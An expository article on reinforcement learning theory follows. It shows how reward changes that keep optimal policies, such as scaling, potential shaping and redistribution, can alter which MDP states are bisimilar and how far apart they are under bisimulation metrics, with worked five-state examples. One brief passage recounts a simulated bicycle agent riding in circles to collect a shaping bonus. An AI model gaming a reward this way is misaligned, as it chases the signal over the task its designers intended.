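# Reward changes that keep optimal policies but alter which states are bisimilar

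## Equivalent rewards and equivalent states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, which determines which behaviour is best. It is also part of the most common definition of when two situations are equivalent, a relation called bisimulation. But many different reward functions make the same behaviour best, and bisimulation can group situations differently depending on which of these functions is used.

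### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has finite sets of states and actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s') for that move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, and the return is the sum of all the discounted rewards. Often only the average reward over possible next states matters, so R(s,a) denotes the average of R(s,a,s') weighted by P(s'|s,a).

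A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from s. Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking a first and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · (the average of V*(s') over the next state s')

V*(s) is then the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions, and the optimal advantage A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) measures how much the agent loses by starting with a. The advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Ties can give an MDP many optimal policies, but V*, Q* and A* are each unique, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

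Take an MDP with five states (s1, s2, t, v and u), two actions (a and b) and γ = 0.5. Both actions lead with certainty to u from every state, including u itself. The rewards and the resulting values and advantages are as follows.

| State | R(s,a) | R(s,b) | V* | A*(s,a) | A*(s,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| t | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
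| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward in u is always zero, so the return from any other state equals the first reward. Action b is the only optimal action in every state except u, where both actions are optimal.

### Equivalent states

Planning gets expensive as states multiply, and the early work on equivalence had the practical aim of shrinking the model. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted algorithms for minimising automata to this purpose. Givan, Dean and Greig then compared several notions of state equivalence in 2003 and settled on bisimulation, which came from the study of concurrent processes and originally involved no rewards at all. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate their definition. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if any two related states x and y satisfy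 two conditions for every action a:

- R(x,a) = R(y,a);
- for every class C of the relation, the probability of landing somewhere in C is the same from x as from y.

The definition seems circular, because the test that determines the classes refers to the classes themselves. Taking the largest relation that passes the test resolves this. One can compute it by starting with all states in a single class, splitting that class wherever rewards differ, then splitting any class whose members have different probabilities of reaching the current classes, and repeating until nothing more splits. Ferns and colleagues report that this takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations, for |A| actions and |S| states. The resulting classes partition the states, and the smaller MDP with one state for each class is called the quotient.

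In the five-state example, the reward step alone determines the partition. The reward pairs are (0,1) for s1 and s2, (4,5) for t, (0,3) for v and (0,0) for u. Every action then leads to the same place, so the transition step splits nothing, and the partition is {s1,s2}, {t}, {v}, {u}.

Bisimilar states always have the same optimal value, but states with the same optimal value need not be bisimilar. For example, a state that gave a reward of 1 for either action and then led to u would have the same value as s1 without being bisimilar to it. The definition also doesn't depend on which action is best. Action b is better than action a by exactly 1 in both s1 and t, yet the two states are in different classes because bisimulation compares the rewards themselves, which differ by 4 between the states.

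Exact equality is also a brittle requirement. Raise the reward for b in s2 from 1 to 1.001 and s1 and s2 separate, although for any practical purpose they are as alike as before. Bisimulation metrics replace the yes-or-no answer with a distance. In the form that Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, use, the distance satisfies

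d(x,y) = max over a of [ |R(x,a) − R(y,a)| + γ W(d) ]

where W(d) is the Wasserstein distance (or Kantorovich metric) between the next-state distributions that a produces from x and from y. Ferns and colleagues explain it as a shipping problem. Treat the first distribution as goods in stock at the various states and the second as orders to fill. Moving a unit of probability from one state to another costs the distance d between them, and W is the cost of the cheapest shipping plan. Suppose an action leads from x to s1 for certain, and from y to s1 or t with equal chances. Half of the probability must travel from s1 to t. If those states are 4 apart, W is 2, which adds γ · 2 = 1 to the distance between x and y under that action.

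The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by iteration, starting with all distances at zero and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to the latest result. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, and Panangaden and colleagues use this to show that exactly one solution exists. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the distance between them is zero.

For the five-state example, one round is enough. Because all actions lead to u, the Wasserstein term is zero and d is the larger of the two reward differences. The distance is 0 between s1 and s2, 2 between s1 and v, and 4 between t and either s1 or v. The distance always bounds the difference in optimal value, but sometimes loosely, as with t and v, whose optimal values differ by only 2.

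Ferns and colleagues use a slightly different version. They first rescale all rewards to the range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the spread, and they weight the two terms. With the weights they suggest as natural, 1 − γ for rewards and γ for transitions, their distances are 1 − γ times those the unweighted formula gives for the same rewards. They describe the rescaling as involving no loss of generality, so they already treat some different rewards as interchangeable.

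Bisimulation also compares only actions with the same label. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden's *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* gives the example of a cross-shaped grid whose only reward is at the centre. Going south from the tip of the north arm is the same problem as going north from the tip of the south arm, but no two states in the grid are bisimilar. An MDP homomorphism allows actions to be renamed. It maps each state x to a state f(x) of another MDP, and maps the actions in x to actions in f(x) using a separate map for each x, so that rewards and the probabilities of reaching each group of merged states agree. With renaming, the 25 cells group naturally into the centre and six rings of four. Homomorphisms preserve optimal values, and an optimal policy for the small model translates back into an optimal policy for the large one. Renaming changes nothing in the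 five-state example, because no two of the four reward pairs match even with a and b swapped.

These tools are still in regular use. For instance, in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) has an agent begin learning on a coarse version of its task and refine that version once the learning error has fallen to the size of the error from coarseness. A bisimulation metric bounds the error from coarseness. Both homomorphisms and metrics still compare rewards, as the original definition does.

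### Equivalent rewards

The simplest way to change a reward without changing the optimal policies is to multiply it by a positive number c. This multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant k to every reward also preserves the ranking, because it adds k/(1 − γ) to every return, which is 2k when γ = 0.5.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ of the states, the potential, and replace the reward by

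R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Designers of learning agents wanted something like this because extra rewards meant as hints can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on potential shaping, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start, collecting the bonus on each lap. Shaping with a potential also penalises moving away. Along any path, the γΦ(s') term from each step cancels the −Φ(s') term from the next after discounting, leaving only −Φ(s) from the starting state s. Every policy's return from s therefore drops by Φ(s), so V* becomes V* − Φ, Q* becomes Q* − Φ, and the advantage A* does not change.

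Adding a constant k is a special case, with Φ equal to −k/(1 − γ) in every state. This requires a process that never ends, because Skalse and colleagues set the potential to zero in terminal states, where an episode stops. State u in the example loops but is not terminal, so its potential may take any value. Another special case is Φ = V*, which Klassen mentions because it makes every optimal value zero and the learning problem easy. The expected reward then becomes R(s,a) + γ · (average V* of the next state) − V*(s), which is A*(s,a), the advantage form of the reward.

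In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved a partial converse, that without further assumptions about the MDP, any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy optimal under the new reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse with a necessary qualification, "up to the standard positive affine transformation", which covers scaling and added constants. The converse concerns changes that must preserve optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities and original reward are. Someone who knows both can choose from a wider range of changes that preserve optimal policies.

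Part of that freedom is what Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, which changes how the reward varies with the next state while keeping R(s,a) the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for both can be redistributed as 4 for one and 0 for the other. A transition that cannot happen can have any reward. In the five-state example, where nothing is random, redistribution can change only the rewards for these impossible transitions.

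The widest family is the optimality-preserving transformations. A new reward R₂ belongs to it, for given transition probabilities, if some function Ψ of the states satisfies

R₂(s,a) + γ · (the average of Ψ(s') over the next state s') ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the old reward. Ψ is simply the optimal value function of the new reward. All the changes above fit the pattern: scaling has Ψ = cV*, shaping has Ψ = V* − Φ, and redistribution leaves Ψ = V*. But the condition allows much more. One may pick any Ψ at all, give the optimal actions whatever reward makes the two sides equal, and give each other action any smaller reward. Changing the rewards in v from (0,3) to (2,3) is an example. No combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution has that effect, since scaling stretches the advantages of all states by one common factor and the other two leave them alone.

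Rewards that a given family of transformations connects to one another form a reward class. The choice of family matters a great deal, and how much an observer can learn about the reward depends on the kind of behaviour observed. Skalse and colleagues work this out for an observer who knows the transition probabilities and has unlimited data. An observer who sees which actions are optimal in every state learns the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. In the five-state example, this means the ten expected rewards need only satisfy R(s,b) > R(s,a) for s = s1, s2, t and v, and R(u,a) = R(u,b).

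An imperfect agent's behavior reveals more about its reward than an optimal agent's does. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where β measures how reliably it prefers better actions. With β = 1 it picks b about 73% of the time in s1, s2 and t, about 95% of the time in v, and half the time in u. An observer who knows β can calculate the advantages from these frequencies, and so learns the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. This still leaves a large class of possible rewards. For example, the frequencies in t are the same whether the rewards there are (4,5) or (0,1), because shaping with a potential of 4 in t and 0 elsewhere turns one into the other.

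Economists met the same limit when they tried to infer people's preferences from their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that such data leave essentially only a potential for each state undetermined. The usual remedy is to add a rule that picks one reward from the class as its standard form. For agents with this kind of randomness, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) simply uses the logarithm of the observed action probabilities as the reward. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a fixed representative for each class of rewards connected by shaping, to avoid counting one objective many times. Any member of the class works for predicting or reproducing behaviour in the same environment,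 so the rule can be chosen for convenience.

### Which states correspond

The reward can also be used to match states between models. If an agent finds that its model of the world is wrong and replaces it, and its goals refer to states of the old model, it has to work out what those goals mean in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The right-hand ends of the two corridors obviously correspond, but the middle of the five positions has no obvious counterpart among the four.

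De Blanc's procedure compares transitions and sensor readings but not rewards. Bisimulation for MDPs is the natural alternative for an agent whose goals take the form of a reward, since it merges two states only when they agree in everything that affects future reward. A new state corresponds to an old one if, for every action, the two have the same expected reward and the same chances of leading to corresponding states. This test requires specific reward numbers, such as (4,5) or (0,1), but behaviour determines them only up to a class of equivalent rewards. Which member of that class should the agent use to decide which states correspond, and is there any reason beyond convention to prefer it?

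## What each reward change does to the partition and the metric

How much the choice of reward matters depends on how much the partition and the metric vary among rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Some reward changes leave both unchanged, but potential shaping can change them greatly without changing the agent's behaviour.

### What behaviour reveals about the reward

The cancellation of potentials along a path is one proof that shaping preserves optimal policies. Another starts from the equation that defines Q*:

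Q*(s,a) = the average over s' of [ R(s,a,s') + γ · max over a' of Q*(s',a') ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and take it away again inside the maximum:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = the average over s' of [ R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ · max over a' of (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s')) ]

This is the equation that defines the optimal action values for the shaped reward, and Q* − Φ solves it. For γ below 1 the solution is unique, so shaping turns Q* into Q* − Φ. This subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so the best actions remain the best. Every other action falls short of the best by the same amount as before, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

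Potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace this result to Porteus in 1975, more than two decades before Ng, Harada and Russell. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) repeats the proof for a potential built from a bisimulation metric. The proof does not show that the metric is preserved, and recomputing the distances from the shaped reward would generally change them.

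*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates Ng, Harada and Russell's converse in full. If a term F(s,a,s') is added to the reward and no potential Φ satisfies F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is optimal after the addition was optimal before it. Such a term can still preserve optimal policies in a particular environment. In the five-state example, adding 2 to the reward for a in state v doesn't change the optimal choice, because b is better than a by 3 there. If b were better by only 1, the same addition would make a the optimal choice.

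The original proof assumes that any state might follow any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) requires only that whenever two different states might follow s, different actions could lead to them. This weaker assumption covers a designer who knows that the environment is a grid but not where its walls are. Shaping is still the only safe addition for that designer, as long as the original reward is also unknown.

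When the environment is known, the optimal policies determine the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 3.2). If a function Ψ meets the condition that defines these transformations, it solves the optimal value equation for the new reward, so the actions that reach equality are exactly the new optimal actions. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of the second meets the condition for Ψ. An observer who sees only one optimal policy can determine the reward to this extent only if that policy takes every optimal action at least sometimes. If the agent always chose a in state u, the observer could not tell whether b is just as good there.

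Theorem 3.3 covers Boltzmann-rational agents, whose choice frequencies determine the advantages. These in turn determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. Suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂, with optimal values V₁ and V₂, have the same advantages A*. Shaping each reward with its own optimal values gives the expected reward A*. So shaping R₁ with Φ = V₁ − V₂ gives the expected rewards of R₂, and any remaining difference is S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward is determined up to the same changes for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

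This class excludes scaling because scaling rewards up makes a Boltzmann-rational agent choose the best action more often. With β = 1, doubling the rewards raises the probability that it chooses b in s1 from 73% to 88%.

### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c leaves the partition unchanged, because equal rewards stay equal, unequal rewards stay unequal, and the transitions don't change. The metric d becomes c·d. Both the reward differences and the transport distances between next-state distributions are multiplied by c, so c·d solves the metric's equation for the new reward, and that solution is unique.

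Since all distances scale together, their order stays the same and each state keeps its nearest neighbours. However, the effect of a fixed threshold for merging states depends on the scale of the rewards. Ferns and colleagues suggest picking a few seed states and grouping each with all states within some distance ε. In the five-state example, suppose s1 is the first seed and ε = 3. State s2 is at distance 0, u at 1, v at 2 and t at 4, so one cluster holds everything except t. Rescaling the rewards only changes the units of the task, but it can change this cluster. Halving them moves t to distance 2, so it joins the others, while multiplying them by ten leaves only s1 and s2 together.

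Rescaling the rewards to the range from 0 to 1, as Ferns and colleagues do, removes this ambiguity within one model, but it makes the unit depend on the model's highest and lowest rewards. Adding a sixth state with a reward of 50 shrinks the rescaled distances among the original five to a tenth of their former size. Using a threshold to compare states from two models also requires a common unit.

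Adding a constant k to every reward, which amounts to shaping with the same potential in every state, doesn't change the differences R(x,a) − R(y,a), so the partition and the metric stay the same.

Adding a constant k to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes actually terminate. A terminal state yields zero reward forever, so the shift applies only to the steps before it, and the agent collects k more times in a longer episode. Suppose that in state x, action a ends the episode with a reward of 1, while b gives 0 and leads back to x. With γ = 0.5, ending at once is worth 1 and looping forever is worth 0, so a is optimal. Adding 2 to both rewards makes ending at once worth 3 and looping forever worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so the optimal policy is now to choose b forever.

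The shift can also change the partition. Before the shift, a state that gives no reward and leads straight to the terminal state is bisimilar to the terminal state. Afterwards it gives a reward of 2 while the terminal state still gives none, so the two are no longer bisimilar. The subtraction in Ferns and colleagues' rescaling leaves the partition unchanged as long as it applies to every state, including absorbing ones.

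### Redistribution across next states

The standard definitions of bisimulation and its metric use only the expected reward R(s,a) and the transition probabilities, so S'-redistribution changes neither.

Some definitions of bisimilarity depend on more than the expected reward. In *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, Joosten and Küfer (2022) compare the probability of each combination of a reward and a class of next states. Suppose an action leads from both x and y to g or h with equal probability and always gives a reward of 2, where g and h belong to different classes. If the reward at x is changed to 4 for reaching g and 0 for reaching h, its expected value is still 2, so x and y remain bisimilar in the usual sense. They are no longer bisimilar under Joosten and Küfer's definition, although distinguishing them doesn't help an agent maximise expected return.

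A definition can also be sensitive to how rewards vary across actions. The variant of the ordinary metric for a given policy compares the average rewards that the policy earns in two states. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that averages hide the shape of the reward distribution. It instead draws an action independently in each state according to the policy and takes the average absolute difference between the rewards. If the reward of an action is its expected reward, S'-redistribution still makes no difference. Under this revised definition, a state can differ from itself. If the policy chooses a and b equally often in t, the two draws differ half the time, and the average reward difference is 0.5.

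### Potential shaping

In the five-state example, every action leads to u, so shaping adds γΦ(u) − Φ(s) to the rewards for both actions, a and b, in state s. The table shows their expected rewards under the original reward and two shaped versions.

| State | Original | Φ(s2) = 2, zero elsewhere | Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| s2 | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| t | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | (−1, 0) |
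| v | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) |
| u | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The original reward gives four bisimulation classes. Shaping it with a potential of 2 at s2 gives five, because s1 and s2 are no longer bisimilar. Shaping it with Φ = V* gives three: {s1,s2,t}, {v} and {u}. All three rewards give the same advantages, so a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves identically under each.

No potential can reduce the example to fewer than three classes. In this example, shaping changes both rewards in a state by the same amount, so the reward for b minus the reward for a stays at 1 in s1, s2 and t, 3 in v, and 0 in u. In general, Φ = V* gives the coarsest partition that shaping can produce, because states that are bisimilar under any shaped reward also have the same advantages.

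Joosten and Küfer merge states on a much larger scale. Their newsvendor orders papers each day using a demand forecast that may be off by a small amount. Each day is a separate state. Rewards vary with the forecast, so in general no two days match, even if actions can be renamed. Joosten and Küfer subtract from each day's profit what an order equal to the forecast would have earned, and rename each order as its difference from the forecast. All the days then match, so the infinite sequence of states merges into one.

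A short calculation shows that ordinary shaping is enough. Today's order doesn't affect tomorrow, so Joosten and Küfer set γ to zero, and shaping simply subtracts Φ(s). In their numerical example a paper costs 5 and sells for 7. If the forecast is F, the newsvendor orders n papers more than that, and demand misses the forecast by d, the profit is

7(F + min(d,n)) − 5(F + n) = 2F + 7·min(d,n) − 5n

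Only the first term, 2F, depends on the forecast. Using it as the potential (20, 40 and 30 for forecasts of 10, 20 and 15) removes every difference between the days. Joosten and Küfer's method permits any reward change that keeps the optimal policies, but they don't address which change would shrink a model the most.

Merging of this kind takes a carefully chosen potential, whereas almost any potential splits states. Take two different states s and t and any action a. Let P_s and P_t be the lists of probabilities with which a leads from s and from t to each state, and let e_s be the list with 1 for s and 0 for every other state. After shaping, the reward gap between s and t is

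R(s,a) − R(t,a) + [ γ(P_s − P_t) − (e_s − e_t) ] · Φ

where the dot means multiplying each entry in the brackets by the potential of the matching state and adding up the results. The gap is linear in Φ. The coefficient of Φ(s) is γ(P(s|s,a) − P(s|t,a)) − 1. A difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so this coefficient is at most γ − 1, which is negative. Whatever the potentials of the other states are, exactly one value of Φ(s) closes the gap.

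If the potentials are drawn independently at random from a continuous range, the chance of hitting the one value that closes the gap between two given states is zero. A finite MDP has finitely many pairs of states, so with probability 1 no gap closes and every state ends up in a class of its own. This holds for any original reward and any transitions, even in a perfectly symmetrical world where every reward was zero. Renaming actions doesn't prevent this, because the coefficient is just as negative when the two states use different actions. Terminal states must have zero potential, but the argument still separates each non-terminal state from every other state.

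The argument requires γ < 1. Without discounting, a potential adds Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 to the reward of a state that loops on itself forever, so it cannot separate two such states. The metric also becomes harder to define. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) explains that the metric's equation may then have infinitely many solutions and that distances can be infinite. For example, two looping states with rewards of 0 and 1 at every step are infinitely far apart because the difference adds up forever.

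The potentials people use in practice are rarely random. In a grid-world experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential was minus the number of steps to the goal along rows and columns, divided by 0.8. Mirror-image cells are equally far from the goal, so they receive equal potentials. A potential leaves all existing classes whole if and only if it is constant on each of them. Bisimilar states must have equal optimal values, so if x and y were bisimilar but Φ(x) ≠ Φ(y), their new optimal values V* − Φ differ and they are no longer bisimilar. If Φ is constant on every class, x and y also have the same average potential at the next step, because they reach each class with the same probability. Their shaped rewards then still match, so no class splits. The condition must hold for all classes at once, because a class with a constant potential can still split if its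 members lead to states that the potential has separated.

A small random potential also changes the metric much less than the partition. If the largest and smallest potentials differ by δ, shaping changes the reward gap between any two states by at most (1 + γ)δ. Summing these changes over all steps, with discounting, shows that no distance changes by more than (1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, every class may split, but states that were in the same class are still at most 0.003 apart. The partition is so sensitive partly because bisimilarity requires exact equality.

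But a reward class contains potentials of every size, and large ones move states far apart. Ferns and colleagues proved that a bisimulation metric bounds the difference in optimal value, and Zurek and colleagues extend such bounds to undiscounted problems. For the unweighted metric the reason is simple. The optimal values of x and y can differ through their immediate rewards or through the average values of their next states, and the shipping cost W(d) is at least as large as the second difference if d bounds the differences in value between the next states. Shaping turns V* into V* − Φ, so the distance d_Φ under the shaped reward satisfies

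d_Φ(s,t) ≥ |V*(s) − V*(t) − Φ(s) + Φ(t)|

If s2 has a potential of 2, the lower bound on the distance between s1 and s2 is 2, which is also their exact distance. Raising the potential to 1,000 puts these formerly identical states at least 1,000 apart without changing the agent's behavior.

Shaping can also reorder distances without changing the partition. Originally, s1 is at distance 2 from v and 4 from t. A potential of 3 in t and zero elsewhere changes the rewards in t to (1,2). The four classes remain, but s1 is now at distance 1 from t and still at distance 2 from v. An agent that transfers knowledge to s1 from whichever state is closer would switch from v to t.

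The potential that gives the fewest classes does not give the smallest distances. With Φ = V*, the lower bound is zero for every pair, but s1 and v are still 2 apart. A potential of 1 in v and 0 elsewhere changes v's rewards to (−1, 2), which are only 1 away from s1's rewards of (0, 1), but it gives four classes rather than three. Someone who wants to merge nearby states may therefore prefer a different potential from someone who merges only exact matches.

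### Changes that keep the partition but not the policy

Shaping keeps the policy and can change the partition, but other reward changes can do the reverse. If −R(s,a) replaces every R(s,a) in the five-state example, equal rewards remain equal, so the four classes stay the same. The agent's choice reverses in every state where it had a preference, and a is now the only optimal action in s1, s2, t and v.

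Changing the sign of every reward also leaves the metric unchanged, because the metric depends on rewards only through their absolute differences. Zurek and colleagues describe it as a game between two players who start from a pair of states. A challenger picks one of the states and an action, trying to expose a difference in reward. A matcher answers from the other state, with the same action in the ordinary version, and chooses how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger collects the absolute difference between the two rewards, and play continues from the next pair. The distance between the two starting states is the discounted total that the challenger can secure.

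Applying any one-to-one function to R(s,a) preserves the partition; negation is one example. The function must be applied to expected rewards, because averaging transformed rewards generally gives a different result from transforming their average. Such a function can change the optimal policy even if it preserves the order of the rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 4 now and nothing later, while another gives 3 now and 3 at the next step. With γ = 0.5, the second action is better, with a return of 4.5 compared with 4. Cubing the rewards preserves their order but makes the first action better, with a return of 64 compared with 40.5.

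Skalse and colleagues compare how much different objects reveal about a reward. They call one object no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same first object also produce the same second object. The partition and the set of optimal policies are incomparable, because negating a reward can change the optimal policies without changing the partition, and shaping can change the partition without changing the optimal policies. They also prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone. For instance, someone who knows the optimal actions in the five-state example and that s1 and t are not bisimilar can rule out the advantage form.

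The optimal Q-function determines both the partition and the metric, because R(s,a) equals Q*(s,a) minus γ times the average V* of the next state. Human comparisons can also determine both. Suppose a person repeatedly compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one more reliably the more their returns differ. Skalse and colleagues show that if the stretches may have any length and the observer knows how noisy the choices are, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, and therefore the partition. The result depends on including stretches as short as a single transition, or even an empty one. If the person compares only complete trajectories from the starting states, the choices don't reveal any potential that is equal in all starting states, so they no longer determine the partition.

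## The view that the reward as stated should decide

The simplest view is that the reward given with the task should determine which states are bisimilar. On this view, the reward is as much a part of the model as the transition probabilities, so shaping it produces a different model that happens to have the same optimal policies. The two models can have different partitions without paradox, just as two different equations can have the same solution.

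Dean and Givan's original algorithm fits this view. It starts from a partition that contains whatever distinctions the user cares about. In classical planning, that partition might separate states that satisfy the goal from states that don't. For an MDP, it groups states by immediate reward. The dynamics determine every later split, but the user has to supply the initial partition, and shaping changes it.

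### What the quotient preserves

Dean and Givan proved that solving the quotient exactly gives an exact solution of the original MDP, and Givan, Dean and Greig built their 2003 account of bisimulation around the same use. But bisimulation preserves much more than optimal policies. If x and y are bisimilar, any fixed sequence of actions gives the same expected reward at every step from both. The first rewards match by definition, and the first action leads to each bisimulation class with the same probability from x as from y, so the argument repeats at the next step. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version in which bisimilar states produce the same sequences of rewards with the same probabilities.

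They also show that the converse fails. Suppose state x leads to p or q with equal probability. After p the reward is 1 forever, and after q it is 2 forever. State y always leads to m, which then leads to the same two futures with equal probability. If there is only one action, x and y produce identical reward sequences, but they are not bisimilar because m is not bisimilar to p or q.

This distinction matters once the agent has a choice. Suppose p, q and m each have a second action that leads to a reward of 1.5 forever. Any fixed sequence of actions still produces the same rewards from x and y. But an agent that starts in x can take the second action in p and not in q, which gives it 1.75 per step on average. An agent that starts in y must choose before it knows which rewards will follow, and it can't average more than 1.5. So a relation that preserves the value of policies has to account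 for when the agent gets information as well as which rewards follow.

A policy that acts the same way in bisimilar states therefore has the same value in each of them. Its value can differ if it acts differently in them. For example, s1 and s2 are bisimilar, but a policy that picks a in s1 and b in s2 earns 0 from s1 and 1 from s2.

Learning gives another reason to keep the stated reward. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, describe bisimulation as making the fewest distinctions an agent needs to predict its next reward and next state. They note that an agent cannot in general learn an optimal policy without these predictions, even if a coarser grouping can represent one. Suppose an agent treats s1 and t as one state, as the partition for the advantage form does, but still receives the original rewards. Action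 a then sometimes yields 0 and sometimes 4, and the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Shaping the rewards with V* would remove the inconsistency, but the agent is still trying to learn V*.

### How the metric bounds values

The metric extends these guarantees to states that are only roughly alike, through its bound on differences in optimal value. In the unweighted form that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives, the bound is

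|V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x,y)

Ferns and colleagues make the informal argument about rewards and shipping costs exact by computing values and distances side by side. Start with V₀ = 0 and d₀ = 0, and let Vₙ and dₙ be the results after n rounds of the usual updates. Suppose |Vₙ(u) − Vₙ(v)| ≤ dₙ(u,v) for all pairs of states, which is true at the start. The best achievable values in x and y can differ by no more than the largest difference under any one action, so

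|Vₙ₊₁(x) − Vₙ₊₁(y)| ≤ max over a of [ |R(x,a) − R(y,a)| + γ · |average Vₙ after x − average Vₙ after y| ]

A shipping plan pairs up the probability of the two next-state distributions, and the values within each pair differ by at most dₙ, so the averages differ by at most W(dₙ). The right-hand side is then at most dₙ₊₁(x,y), so the bound holds in every round and in the limit. With weights c_R on rewards and c_T on transitions, the left side becomes c_R · |V*(x) − V*(y)|, and c_T must be at least γ. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) states the condition this way: the metric must weight future distances at least as much as the value function weights future rewards.

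Zurek and colleagues use their game between a challenger and a matcher to sketch a different proof. If the challenger follows an optimal policy from x, the matcher's replies from y define a policy whose value is within d(x,y) of V*(x), apart from an arbitrarily small error. The same argument works when the challenger's policy is not optimal, so any policy from x has a counterpart from y, possibly using memory and randomness, whose value differs by at most about d(x,y).

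Merging states that are close but not bisimilar introduces an error, which Ferns and colleagues also bound. Their merged model averages the rewards and transition probabilities within each class. Let g(s) be the average distance from s to the members of its class, including s itself. For the unweighted metric, the optimal value of the class differs from V*(s) by at most

g(s) + γ/(1 − γ) · (the largest g of any state)

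In the five-state example, merging every state except t gives a class in which action b has an average reward of 1.25 and leads back to the same class. With γ = 0.5, the class has value 2.5, while the true values of its members run from 0 in u to 3 in v. The worst error is 2.5, in u, where the bound is 3. A simpler bound that uses only the clustering radius ε is 2ε/(1 − γ), which equals 12 for ε = 3. On a 5-by-5 grid, Ferns and colleagues also found that the bound based on average distances was much tighter than the simple one, although it loosened as γ rose.

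The bisimulation metric is pessimistic because it covers every policy. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example with γ = 0.9 in which two states both have the optimal value 10K but are 10K apart, where K can be arbitrarily large. The optimal action is a in one state and b in the other, while the metric compares a with a and b with b. Castro's response was a single-policy variant of the metric, which bounds the difference in that policy's value and ignores actions the policy never takes, but still uses the stated reward.

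All these guarantees hold for whichever reward is used in the definition. Bisimulation under a shaped reward preserves the shaped value of every policy. With Φ = V*, the shaped value is V^π − V*, where V^π is the value of policy π under the original reward, so it measures how far each policy falls short of the best. The quotient of the advantage form therefore also carries information about every policy. It shows that choosing a loses 1 relative to acting optimally in both s1 and t, though not that s1 has value 1 and t has value 5.

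An agent inside the five-state MDP never needs those totals, because no action lets it choose between s1 and t, but someone deciding where to start the agent or whether the task is worth running does. The value guarantees therefore favour the stated reward for people who care about its totals, but they give no reason to care about one reward's totals over another's.

### A reward that depends only on the state

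In a variant of the view, one reward in the class is privileged. The usual candidate is a reward R(s) that depends only on the state, so actions matter only through the states they lead to. If the class contained exactly one such reward, it would be a natural choice for the true description of the task.

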